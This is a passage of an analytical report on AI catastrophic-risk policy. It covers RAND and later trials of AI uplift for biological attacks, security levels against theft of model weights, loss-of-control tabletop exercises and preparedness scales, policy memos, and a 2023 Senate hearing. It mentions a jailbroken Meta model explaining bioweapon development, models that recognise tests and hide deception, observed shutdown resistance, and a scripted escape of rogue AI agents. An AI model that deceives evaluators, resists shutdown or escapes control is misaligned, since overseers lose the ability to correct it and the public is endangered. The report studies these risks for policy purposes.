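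| Jailbreaking experts, with LLM B | 1 | 5.24 |

In the main comparison, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan was good enough to serve as the basis for an effective attack. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not plan such an attack.

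However, the study had only twelve plans and could have missed a moderate benefit. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Team members' skills seemed to matter more than access to a model. The jailbreaking experts wrote the best plan, but RAND attributed this mainly to their careful reading of academic papers. Only four experts scored their plan, and it did not go through the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

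LLM A also refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to web searches. The experiment therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, so it can't show what an unrestricted model would have contributed. It also covered only planning, and laboratory work would probably have been harder.

RAND announced that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by nonstate groups. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) thought this might overstate a finding about written plans. He added that RAND had not named the two models it tested, which makes it hard to tell whether the result applies to others. He had similar doubts about an OpenAI experiment from the same period, which found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", or extra ability. The uplift would have been statistically significant without a correction that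 some critics considered inappropriate.

Alstott's testimony and the RAND study don't strictly contradict each other. A chatbot that repeats what is on Wikipedia does assist an attacker, but it adds little to the risk. But senators probably understood him to mean that the models made attacks substantially easier, and the study found no evidence of that for models available when he spoke. He had presented a question as settled while RAND was investigating it. A preliminary report in October 2023 still left the practical effect of the models' troubling answers to future research (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023).

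### What later tests found

The 2024 result went out of date quickly, as Mouton and colleagues had warned it might. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described models as substantially better than before at tests of biological weapons expertise. It was still unclear how much the models would help a real attacker, partly because much of the evidence is secret and some tests are prohibited.

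AI companies' own tests gave similar evidence that year. The online research report *Bioweapons* reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked in the 94th percentile among expert virologists, and that Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because of biological risks. Both companies concluded that their models were approaching the threshold at which their policies called for stronger safeguards. These were precautions, and a high score on a virology test does not show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

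RAND then published a conclusion almost opposite to its earlier one. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held long technical conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They argued that safety assessments gave false comfort by treating tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words, as a barrier, because models could explain much more of the work than those assessments assumed. But the paper relied on case studies and conversations without a comparison group, so it can't show how much the models added to what a determined person could learn elsewhere.

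Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill more directly in a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, participants attempted five tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. They received instruction only in safety and the use of language models.

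Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

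*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a very different result for work done on a computer, where access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. An official who saw only that experiment would probably overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory, while one who saw only the laboratory trial might miss how much the models help with knowledge and design.

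RAND's work in 2026 has concentrated on the computer side. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological software, which might reduce the expertise a person needs. In August, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) reported that many benchmark tasks are no longer very informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

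The January 2024 finding is therefore a poor guide to current models. Later evidence suggests that AI helps substantially with knowledge and computer work but offers a smaller, uncertain benefit in the laboratory. The laboratory result is also becoming outdated, since Hong and colleagues tested models that are now well over a year old.

### Five security levels for model weights

A model's weights, or parameters, contain most of what its developer paid for. An attacker who steals them doesn't need to train a model and can remove the stolen model's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defined a set of security levels in response to this risk. It cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent for producing a thousand tokens with a finished model.

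Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. Experts then helped rate how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scored above 1 for the method the defence was meant to stop. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for the top two classes, so a company worried only about ordinary criminals does not need to defend against them.

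| Level | What the system should probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | Individual professionals, and skilled groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
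| SL5 | Those powers' top-priority operations | The most capable states, using dedicated teams and immense resources |

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. At SL2, a company keeps the weights on servers and off employees' laptops. SL3 also guards against thieves who may already work at the company, so few people can reach the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and at one megabyte a second a thief would need about 12 days to copy one terabyte.

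In one respect, the evidence behind the security levels is stronger than the evidence on biological attacks, because RAND could draw on real intrusions. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against other targets, and at least one of the leading models of its time had leaked. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about states, whose most advanced operations rarely become public. The top levels, which matter most for catastrophic risk, therefore rely more on judgement than the lower ones.

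RAND's security levels describe how to stop a given attacker, but RAND did not specify how dangerous a model must be before it needs SL3 or SL5. Companies' safety policies, or a law, have to set those thresholds. RAND also designed the levels to stop human attackers, although many of the same controls would hinder a model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer.

The numbering is nevertheless now widely used. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses RAND's levels to recommend security for models with dangerous capabilities. In *Security*, a talk on data centre security, the speaker assumed that most of the audience had read RAND's report. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest level into something companies can adopt. The first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out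 requirements for data centres.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the approach to the know-how behind AI systems, with 44 methods of attack and another five security levels. Know-how is harder to protect because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

Officials can use the levels to ask a company which attackers it could stop, but the answer is harder to check. RAND offered the levels as guidance and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company can claim to meet SL3 without an outside inspection.

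### Exercises on loss of control

Loss of control is hard to study in either of these ways. Researchers have no past cases on the scale they fear, and they can't release an uncontrolled AI system to see what it does. RAND has therefore used tabletop exercises, in which people play officials who discuss a scripted crisis. Girven, who works on the exercises, says they aim to bring structured feedback to an area of policy that is "still largely speculative".

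In spring 2025 RAND began four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In each two-hour meeting, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

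The participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

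A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first days about who was behind an attack could be disastrous. Participants therefore wanted to be able to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. For a rogue AI, they wanted a private channel to China, backups for essential systems and some way to counterattack, with ideas ranging from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

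The exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is, because the AI's escape was written into the script. That premise also affected some of the conclusions. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be almost impossible, but in their scenario it had already spread worldwide. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the last run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND's staff chose the main lessons from the notes.

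The list of missing capabilities is the more useful result, because readers can check it against what the government has. Smith and colleagues planned to repeat the scenario with some of those capabilities in place, such as rapid tracing of attacks, to see whether they helped. That would make the exercise more like an experiment, although using a scripted crisis would still limit what anyone could learn from it.

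RAND has greatly expanded the programme. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. More runs reduce the influence of any one group, but they can't correct an assumption that every run shares.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising and concluded that AI races are destabilising and international cooperation is crucial. Its evidence was the experience of the people who ran the games, so it is hard to separate the players' behaviour from the designers' view of the world. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports the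 prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* called the findings preliminary but still recommended that governments act immediately. Urgent action may be reasonable when the possible harm is large, but the case for it has to come from the underlying risk analysis, not from a day of discussion.

### From a scenario to a warning sign

Preparedness studies try to give officials a trigger for acting before a crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrowed from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where governments prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing, and used loss of control as one of three test cases. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that experts still disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs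 to watch. Companies' safety frameworks had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of loss of control, agreed criteria for detecting it, regular drills by developers and possibly mandatory incident reports.

A graded scale is one way to supply the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* assigns level 2 to isolated incidents in systems already in use and level 3 to consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence that a system is strategically hiding what it does. At level 5, the means of control have failed and corrections no longer work. The scale gives officials something to monitor, but a system that hides its behaviour well could remain at a low level until it was too late to act.

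Much less work deals with what happens after control fails. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for containing and neutralising an escaped system, along with stronger infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage. The framework helps define the task, but nobody has yet had to contain an escaped system on the scale it considers.

### Do testable risks get too much attention?

Researchers have now produced randomised trials and benchmarks for AI-assisted biological attacks, and companies have set thresholds for them, while work on loss of control has produced definitions, scenarios and proposed warning signs. Officials may put more effort into the biological risk simply because researchers can measure part of it, even if loss of control is equally serious.

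Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some companies' safety policies. But policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of what it means. It is also harder to measure than biological risk, because a company can report a score on a biology test but may have to decide for itself what would count as a warning of loss of control.

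The same problem exists within biology. A model's answers are much easier to test than an attacker's chances of obtaining materials, using a laboratory and avoiding arrest. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) therefore calls for researchers to analyse the whole chain of events and pay more attention to specialised biological models. RAND's 2024 experiment covered one link in that chain, and the novice trial covered part of another.

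The imbalance may reflect ease of testing, but biological misuse also fits the existing duties of security agencies, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Somani and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently in tests and in use. A model that shows no sign of deception may therefore be honest or may have recognised the test, so tests for deception are much better at finding it than at ruling it out. By contrast, if a model fails to help novices in a well-designed trial, that is some evidence that it can't.

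The best argument for testing is that it can correct a risk analysis as well as illustrate it. RAND's experiment weakened the claim its own witness had made to senators. Luca Righetti, whose bioterrorism estimate for GovAI assumed that AI would raise the share of capable graduates by ten percentage points, was also a senior author on the novice trial, which found no such increase. But the trial narrowly failed to rule out a ten-point gain, because the top of its confidence interval is 2.62 times the 6.6% success rate without AI, or about 17%. The comparison is rough because the trial used different people and tasks, but it shows where a larger trial could make the estimate more reliable.

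Claims that were once untestable can also become testable. Resistance to shutdown was mainly a theoretical concern when Carlsmith wrote, but Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have since observed it in AI systems. Tests can therefore inform Carlsmith's third premise, on how much harder it is to build systems that do not seek power. If new evidence raised the probability of that premise from 40% to 60%, his overall estimate would rise from about 5% to 8%.

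Test results provide much less evidence about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow until humanity permanently lost power. If Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, raising the probability of that step from 10% to 80% raises the overall risk estimate from about 1% to 10%, so two officials could accept every test result so far and still disagree by that much.

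## Memos, testimony and drafting help: how proposals reach officials and whether they persuade

Test results and crisis exercises rarely reach officials in their published form. Somebody usually condenses the findings into a policy memo, and memos about AI follow a fairly fixed pattern: a problem, an institution to solve it, a legal power, a cost and answers to the most likely objections.

### What goes into a memo

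In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh start with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, which manufacturers can't simply certify as safe themselves. They write that claims about the safety of AI systems still rely entirely on tests that developers run or buy from vendors of their choice.

The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, oversee them and decide which firm audits which developer. When a developer picks its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire somebody else next time. Financial auditing, one of the memo's models, doesn't fully solve this problem. An independent board oversees the auditors of listed American companies, but each company still chooses its own. Developers that opt in to the clearinghouse system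 would pay fees to support it, so it needs to offer them something worth paying for.

A simpler plan would be for an independent federal agency to test the models itself. Garcia and Siegel Singh think the Supreme Court has made that less promising with its decisions in *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. They therefore address the memo to Congress.

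A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), deals with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, national security agencies develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model that meets the benchmark, before "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies receive it. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the benchmark and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing, though it doesn't name any of the centres RAND runs.

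| Part of the memo | Clearinghouse | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Developers test their own models or choose who does | The NSA helps set the standard and also judges models against it |
| Actor | Congress | The Defense Department, with a smaller task for NIST |
| Legal power | A new statute | The department's existing agreements with the centres |
| Cost | Fees from companies that opt in | $30–75 million in the first year, then $20–50 million a year |
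| An objection answered | Why not rely on an independent agency? Court decisions have weakened such agencies | Why not use CAISI? Its staff may be too few to test models within 30 days |

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) gives the figures behind the second memo. The centres would carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, which implies a continuing cost of roughly $700,000 to $3.3 million each. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres annually. The memo presents these figures as rough starting points, but an official can use them to see quickly whether the proposal would fit an existing budget.

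Neither proposal depends on Carlsmith's argument, most of which wouldn't suit a memo. An official can't act on a chain of conditional probabilities, and opponents can easily attack a disputed premise. A memo also has no obvious place for the value of future generations, the possibility that capable systems would not seek power at all, or an author's doubts about his own estimates.

The second memo keeps part of this reasoning by describing two possible mistakes. The NSA could designate a harmless model and delay its release for nothing, or it could fail to designate a dangerous one. These mistakes correspond to the two states that determine regret, in which the risk is unreal or real, but the memo gives neither state a probability. The cost of testing can therefore be compared with a budget but not with the harm that testing would prevent. The objections answered in the memo are mostly about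 who should test and at what price. Nobody has to ask whether a model might evade human control, and a deceptive model with poor hacking skills could pass the order's benchmark.

Some memos ask for even less. *Policy Recommendations*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Congress to give NIST the full $47.7 million that NIST had requested for AI work in the 2025 fiscal year. Congress decides on agency budgets every year, so members could agree without creating a new body or accepting any particular theory of AI risk.

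### Comments, briefings and draft bills

The most open route to officials is a government request for information, which anyone can answer. GovAI replied to one from the White House in 2023, and many think tanks answered the 2025 request for comments on the AI Action Plan. A reply can be as specific as a memo. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), names an executive order to replace, the requirements to remove from it and the offices that should ease environmental reviews for data centres. The risk analysis may appear only as a citation. ARI (2025), for example, cites a report on emerging catastrophic risks from AI in its endnotes.

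Agencies sometimes quote the replies they receive. *AI System Evaluations*, from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes outside comments by page number, including one in which the Center for American Progress called voluntary measures insufficient. Such a footnote shows that an official read the comment, but it is much weaker evidence that the comment changed a decision.

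The Federation of American Scientists compared its reply with the finished AI Action Plan and found several matches, including a procurement toolbox that closely resembled its recommendation and support for research into how AI models work internally. But it objected to the plan's restrictions on funding for states with certain AI rules and to the removal of diversity and climate change from NIST's risk guidance. An administration can take the suggestions that suit its agenda and ignore the others, and it might have thought of the matching ones anyway.

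Private briefings let officials ask basic questions without embarrassment and discuss matters they can't raise in public. They usually leave no public transcript, so outsiders can't check the claims, but officials can still repeat them in public. At a hearing in September 2023, Senator Maggie Hassan said a researcher had told senators at an AI forum the previous week that his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting Meta's AI system to explain how to develop a biological weapon. She cited this as an example of a jailbreak but didn't say whether the instructions would have worked or were already available online.

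Technical assistance is expert help that outsiders give officials on request, and it can include draft text. It gives a researcher more direct influence on the final law than a briefing does, because a small change to a definition can decide which companies the law covers. The public may never learn who suggested the change, since the legislator's office adopts the text as its own.

Model legislation is a complete bill that any legislator can introduce. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published one in 2024 that would have created a federal agency to license the most dangerous AI systems. A full bill has to settle definitions, penalties and appeals, which a memo can leave vague. It also gives critics exact wording to attack. A charity that urges legislators to pass the bill is lobbying.

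Training programmes teach more people to produce this material. The Federation of American Scientists programme runs part-time for six months and supports people while they develop a proposal of their own and try to get it adopted, whereas some other fellowships place staff in government offices. More than 3,700 people applied to the federation's policy fellowships in 2026. In one earlier memo, a fellow worried that military AI might behave erratically in unfamiliar conditions and recommended that the Defense Department test models before awarding contracts, at an extra cost of $10 million. Matheny's testimony made a similar move from a worry about unpredictable AI to a rule for government buyers.

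### Three institutions at one hearing

Congressional testimony is public and usually permanent, and committees choose the witnesses. On 19 September 2023, Hassan's Senate subcommittee on emerging threats heard from Gregory Allen of CSIS, Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director. All three had worked in government on technology and security. The hearing lasted less than 90 minutes and also covered drones and quantum computing, according to the transcript, *Advanced Technology* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023).

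| | Allen, CSIS | Alstott, RAND | Murdick, CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Falling costs put military capabilities within reach of small groups | Broadly capable AI could spread weapons, and nobody can recall a published model | Many threats compete for officials' limited attention |
| Biological weapons | AI could help people make pathogens that are on no control list | Information has been the last barrier, and AI lowers it | The information barrier is already very low, so other measures probably matter more |
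| Much more capable AI | Governments should design rules for it now | More general intelligence is one of several threats | Nobody really knows how to build superintelligent AI, but governments should watch for it |
| Measures | Licences for the most advanced models | Oversight of chips, training and release | Incident reports, stronger auditing and a review of existing legal powers |

Allen's approach was the most historical. He said the American biological weapons programme employed about 4,000 people in the Second World War, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps in the 1990s with only a handful of trained scientists. In Mosul in 2016, Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in a month with aircraft that typically cost $650. Allen treated AI as just the latest technology to make violence cheaper, so his argument did not depend on an AI system's goals.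 In his written statement, *Advanced Technology* (2023), he also called for cloud companies to check the identity of customers who use or develop advanced models.

Alstott came closest to a classic risk analysis. He warned of irreversible damage and "other threats not yet conceived", and proposed six specific actions in response. Murdick was the only witness to mention existential risk by name, but he did so to suggest that people worried about it should find common ground with those focused on present harms. He thought there was still some time to prepare for a superintelligent system like Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, but that collecting information about harms already happening could not wait. None of the three witnesses set out the power-seeking argument.

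Alstott and Murdick disagreed most sharply about biological weapons. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of AI models is vital if information is the last barrier to making one. If anyone can already find that knowledge, a government would do better to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would also stop people who never use AI. Both supported DNA screening, so a senator could have backed it without deciding who was right.

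When senators questioned them, the witnesses also raised doubts that were missing from their opening statements. Alstott had opened with his claim about AI-assisted biological attacks, but when Hassan asked about the danger, he said that researchers were still working out how large it was and that he couldn't discuss interim results from RAND's experiment. Murdick was cautious about Hassan's idea of hardware that would block unsafe AI from running, saying he knew of no clear way to build it and suggesting basic research.

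Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was already convinced that AI was dangerous and had arrived "more terrified" than hopeful. But he said of the witnesses' recommendations, "I understand about half", and thought it unrealistic to expect senators to work out the safeguards and draft a bill themselves. He asked who should be in charge. Alstott replied that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but none had clear authority over a system likely to kill millions of people. He named Homeland Security, Commerce, Energy and a new independent agency as options. Allen had only just hired staff to write a detailed proposal. The main bills of December 2026 eventually proposed giving the authority to Commerce.

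Senator James Lankford pressed the witnesses to define "responsible AI". Alstott compared it to approving rocket launches. The government has no general theory of a responsible rocket, he said, but it doesn't approve launches that point at people's houses. The analogy explained the aim well but didn't give Lankford a rule to write down, and he answered that Congress would still have to "put something in statutory language". He also disliked Allen's suggestion of giving agencies more flexibility.

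### Whether evidence changes officials' minds

A few experiments have tested whether research changes what officials believe or do. None of them concerned AI risk.

In *What Difference Does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012), Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues randomly divided about 800 online readers with an interest in international development into four groups. Three groups received versions of a brief on whether farming programmes improve children's nutrition: the brief alone, the brief with an opinion piece by a well-known researcher, or the brief with the same piece credited to an unnamed researcher. The fourth group read a brief on another subject. They surveyed readers before and after reading, then again a week and three months later. The nutrition brief helped people without an opinion form one that matched the evidence, but did little to change existing views. The well-known name made people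 more likely to pass the brief on. Many of the volunteers were not officials, and the study relied on self-reported beliefs and actions.

Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) tested whether staff briefings affected co-sponsorship in a US state legislature. Zelizer randomly varied which legislators were briefed on particular bills, and those who were briefed were more likely to sign on as co-sponsors. This is better evidence of influence than a survey, because co-sponsorship is a public commitment. But co-sponsoring requires little of a legislator, and many bills with co-sponsors never become law.

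The study closest to an actual policy decision is *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), in which Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, local leaders were willing to pay to see the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples. In another, the researchers told randomly selected mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

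The Brazilian result is encouraging for think tanks, but tax letters are an unusually easy case. Researchers had already tested them, they cost little, and a mayor could introduce them and soon see the revenue. No trial has shown that licensing frontier models prevents catastrophes. An official reading an AI memo has to accept both a forecast and an untested remedy, so the effect on policy would probably be smaller.

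The policy-brief trial suggests that timing matters too. In 2023 many legislators had no settled opinion on catastrophic AI risk, and a short document could help them form one. By late 2026 AI had become an election issue, and more of them had public positions to defend. If the trial's result applies here, briefs are now more likely to influence technical questions, such as who should choose an auditor, than to change anyone's general view of AI.

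Qualitative research also suggests that personal contact matters. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer (2025) questioned the common advice that researchers should just "translate" their findings for policymakers. They studied two attempts to bring researchers and officials together: the consortium that NIST formed around the US AI Safety Institute, and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network run by the research institute Data & Society. They concluded that simplified communication was not enough, and that research reached policy through relationships between academics, officials and practitioners. They also recommended that academics make more use of existing government channels for outside researchers, which many may not know about.

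Two cases without a comparison group can't show how much difference relationships made, and three of the four researchers worked at Data & Society. They were also mainly interested in the social conditions and harms of AI, not in extinction. Still, their conclusion fits the experiments reasonably well. An official who knows a researcher can ask a question that a memo didn't anticipate, as Hassan did at the hearing. But access then depends on whom officials already know, which favours well-connected organisations whether or not their analysis is better.

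### Research or advocacy

In a series of online essays in 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, then executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued that donors were paying too many people to study AI governance and too few to take finished ideas to officials, write them up as legislation and campaign for them. He said that research has no effect on policy if nobody brings it to someone with power, and that many promising proposals had no organisation working to get them adopted. He had an obvious interest in making this case, because his group was short of money and the essays included an appeal for donations.

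The hearing supports part of his case. Romney and Lankford already took the danger seriously and were asking for an institution and some statutory language. Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, published five months earlier, still needed drafting. The evidence on tax letters also existed before the Brazilian mayors heard about it, and hearing about it was enough to change what some of them did.

The argument for research over advocacy is that advocacy promotes bad proposals as effectively as good ones. Muehlhauser had doubts about many of his own proposals, and a campaign for the wrong one could leave a bad law in place for years. Officials might also trust a research organisation's findings less if it became known for campaigning. Allen told the subcommittee that CSIS takes no policy positions, and RAND takes a similar line.

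A donor would also find it hard to tell whether a shift towards advocacy had worked. Counting meetings with legislators measures influence no better than counting papers does, and a bill that passes usually has many supporters who can claim credit.

The right mixture probably depends on the proposal. Muehlhauser, Murdick and Americans for Responsible Innovation all recommended reporting of AI incidents, so another paper supporting the general idea would add little. Somebody still has to define an incident, choose the agency that receives the reports and persuade a committee to act, which is the work Green-Lowe wanted donors to fund. An international halt needs advocates too, but they also have to show how countries could verify that everyone had stopped, which lobbying cannot establish.

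## RAND and the 2023 US executive order

RAND's work on the 2023 order is the best-known case of a think tank helping to draft AI policy, but the evidence is incomplete. RAND confirms that its researchers advised the officials who prepared the order. Politico reported that the researchers also supplied substantial draft text, but nobody has published the drafts.

### The evidence about RAND's part

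Most of the public claims come from one news story and one letter. Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in the order. On 13 September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to ask about it.

In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz made three claims based on Bordelon's story. He wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted", days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. He added that a RAND spokesperson had later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, but that according to Politico, RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had written "substantial" drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which covers AI safety and security. Alstott used the title of senior information scientist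 when he testified to the Senate in September 2023.

Cruz didn't quote Matheny or say where he had spoken, so it is hard to tell how large a contribution Matheny was describing. Section 4 takes up about 8 of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. Even if RAND had drafted all of Section 4, most of the order, including the parts on workers, immigration, civil rights and privacy, would have come from elsewhere.

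RAND gave a slightly different account in September 2025. A spokesperson said Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's*, which another website reproduced.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Matheny's reported admission was about RAND, while the later denial was about Matheny himself, and "technical expertise" could include draft text. The main disagreement is about scale, since initial recommendations for some provisions sound like much less than substantial drafts.

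| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RAND researchers gave expertise and analysis on request | RAND spokesperson, 2025 | Confirmed by RAND |
| RAND helped draft the order | Matheny, as Politico and Cruz describe his remarks | Reported admission |
| RAND staff wrote "substantial" drafts, mainly for section 4 | Politico, 2023 | Press report that RAND has not publicly confirmed |
| RAND had an "outsized role", and the order captures all six of Alstott's recommendations | Cruz, 2024 | Allegation, though anyone can check the part about the recommendations |
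| Measures that appear in both the testimony and the order came from RAND | Similarity between the texts | Inference |

Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail and name everyone who had worked on the order. He also asked for a list of RAND's meetings with federal staff between June and November 2023, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The answers would have settled much of the question, but RAND does not appear to have published a reply. In the same letter, Cruz accused the Biden administration of using AI safety to control speech and RAND of having close ties to companies that would benefit from the order, but neither accusation helps establish who wrote section 4.

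More evidence may appear from January 2030, five years after Biden left office, when his White House records generally become open to freedom of information requests. Some of those records can stay closed for longer, and RAND's own files are private.

### Alstott's six recommendations

Alstott's testimony is the best public guide to what RAND's staff wanted at the time, although he gave his own opinions, not RAND's. He spoke 41 days before Biden signed the order. His first three recommendations cover an AI model from the computers that train it to its release, and the fourth would help companies and the government share what they learn about faults. The last two deal with gene synthesis, making genetic material to order, which an attacker could use to turn a digital design into a real pathogen.

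| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Required reports, though only from much larger clusters. Told the Commerce Department to propose checks on foreign customers. Set no security standard for clusters | Reporting adopted, customer checks weakened, security dropped |
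| Make developers keep frontier models secure during and after training | Made developers tell the government what security they had | Weakened |
| Have independent assessors examine frontier models, and hold back any that are not safe enough | Made developers report the results of their own tests | Assessment weakened, power to hold back models dropped |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety and security problems | No general equivalent | Dropped |
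| Make suppliers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | Created a framework to encourage checks, and made following it a condition for suppliers to federally funded research | Weakened |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Covered screening in the same framework, without setting a length | Weakened |

The six recommendations contain nine measures. The order includes one roughly as Alstott proposed it, weaker versions of five, and none of the other three. Cruz was right that the two texts cover many of the same subjects, but wrong that the order captured all six recommendations.

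The order differed most from Alstott's proposal on independent assessment. Alstott wanted a risk assessment before training, tests at regular intervals during training and a rigorous safety review before deployment. Under his proposal, a model that failed could be held until its developer fixed the problem. Under section 4.2 of the order, a company that found a dangerous ability had to report the result but could still release the model, because the order gave no official the power to stop it.

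The order called for study of some of the stronger ideas. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend how to regulate models that might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, including possible requirements for safety evaluations. It also told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models whose weights anyone can download, which Alstott had warned senators about.

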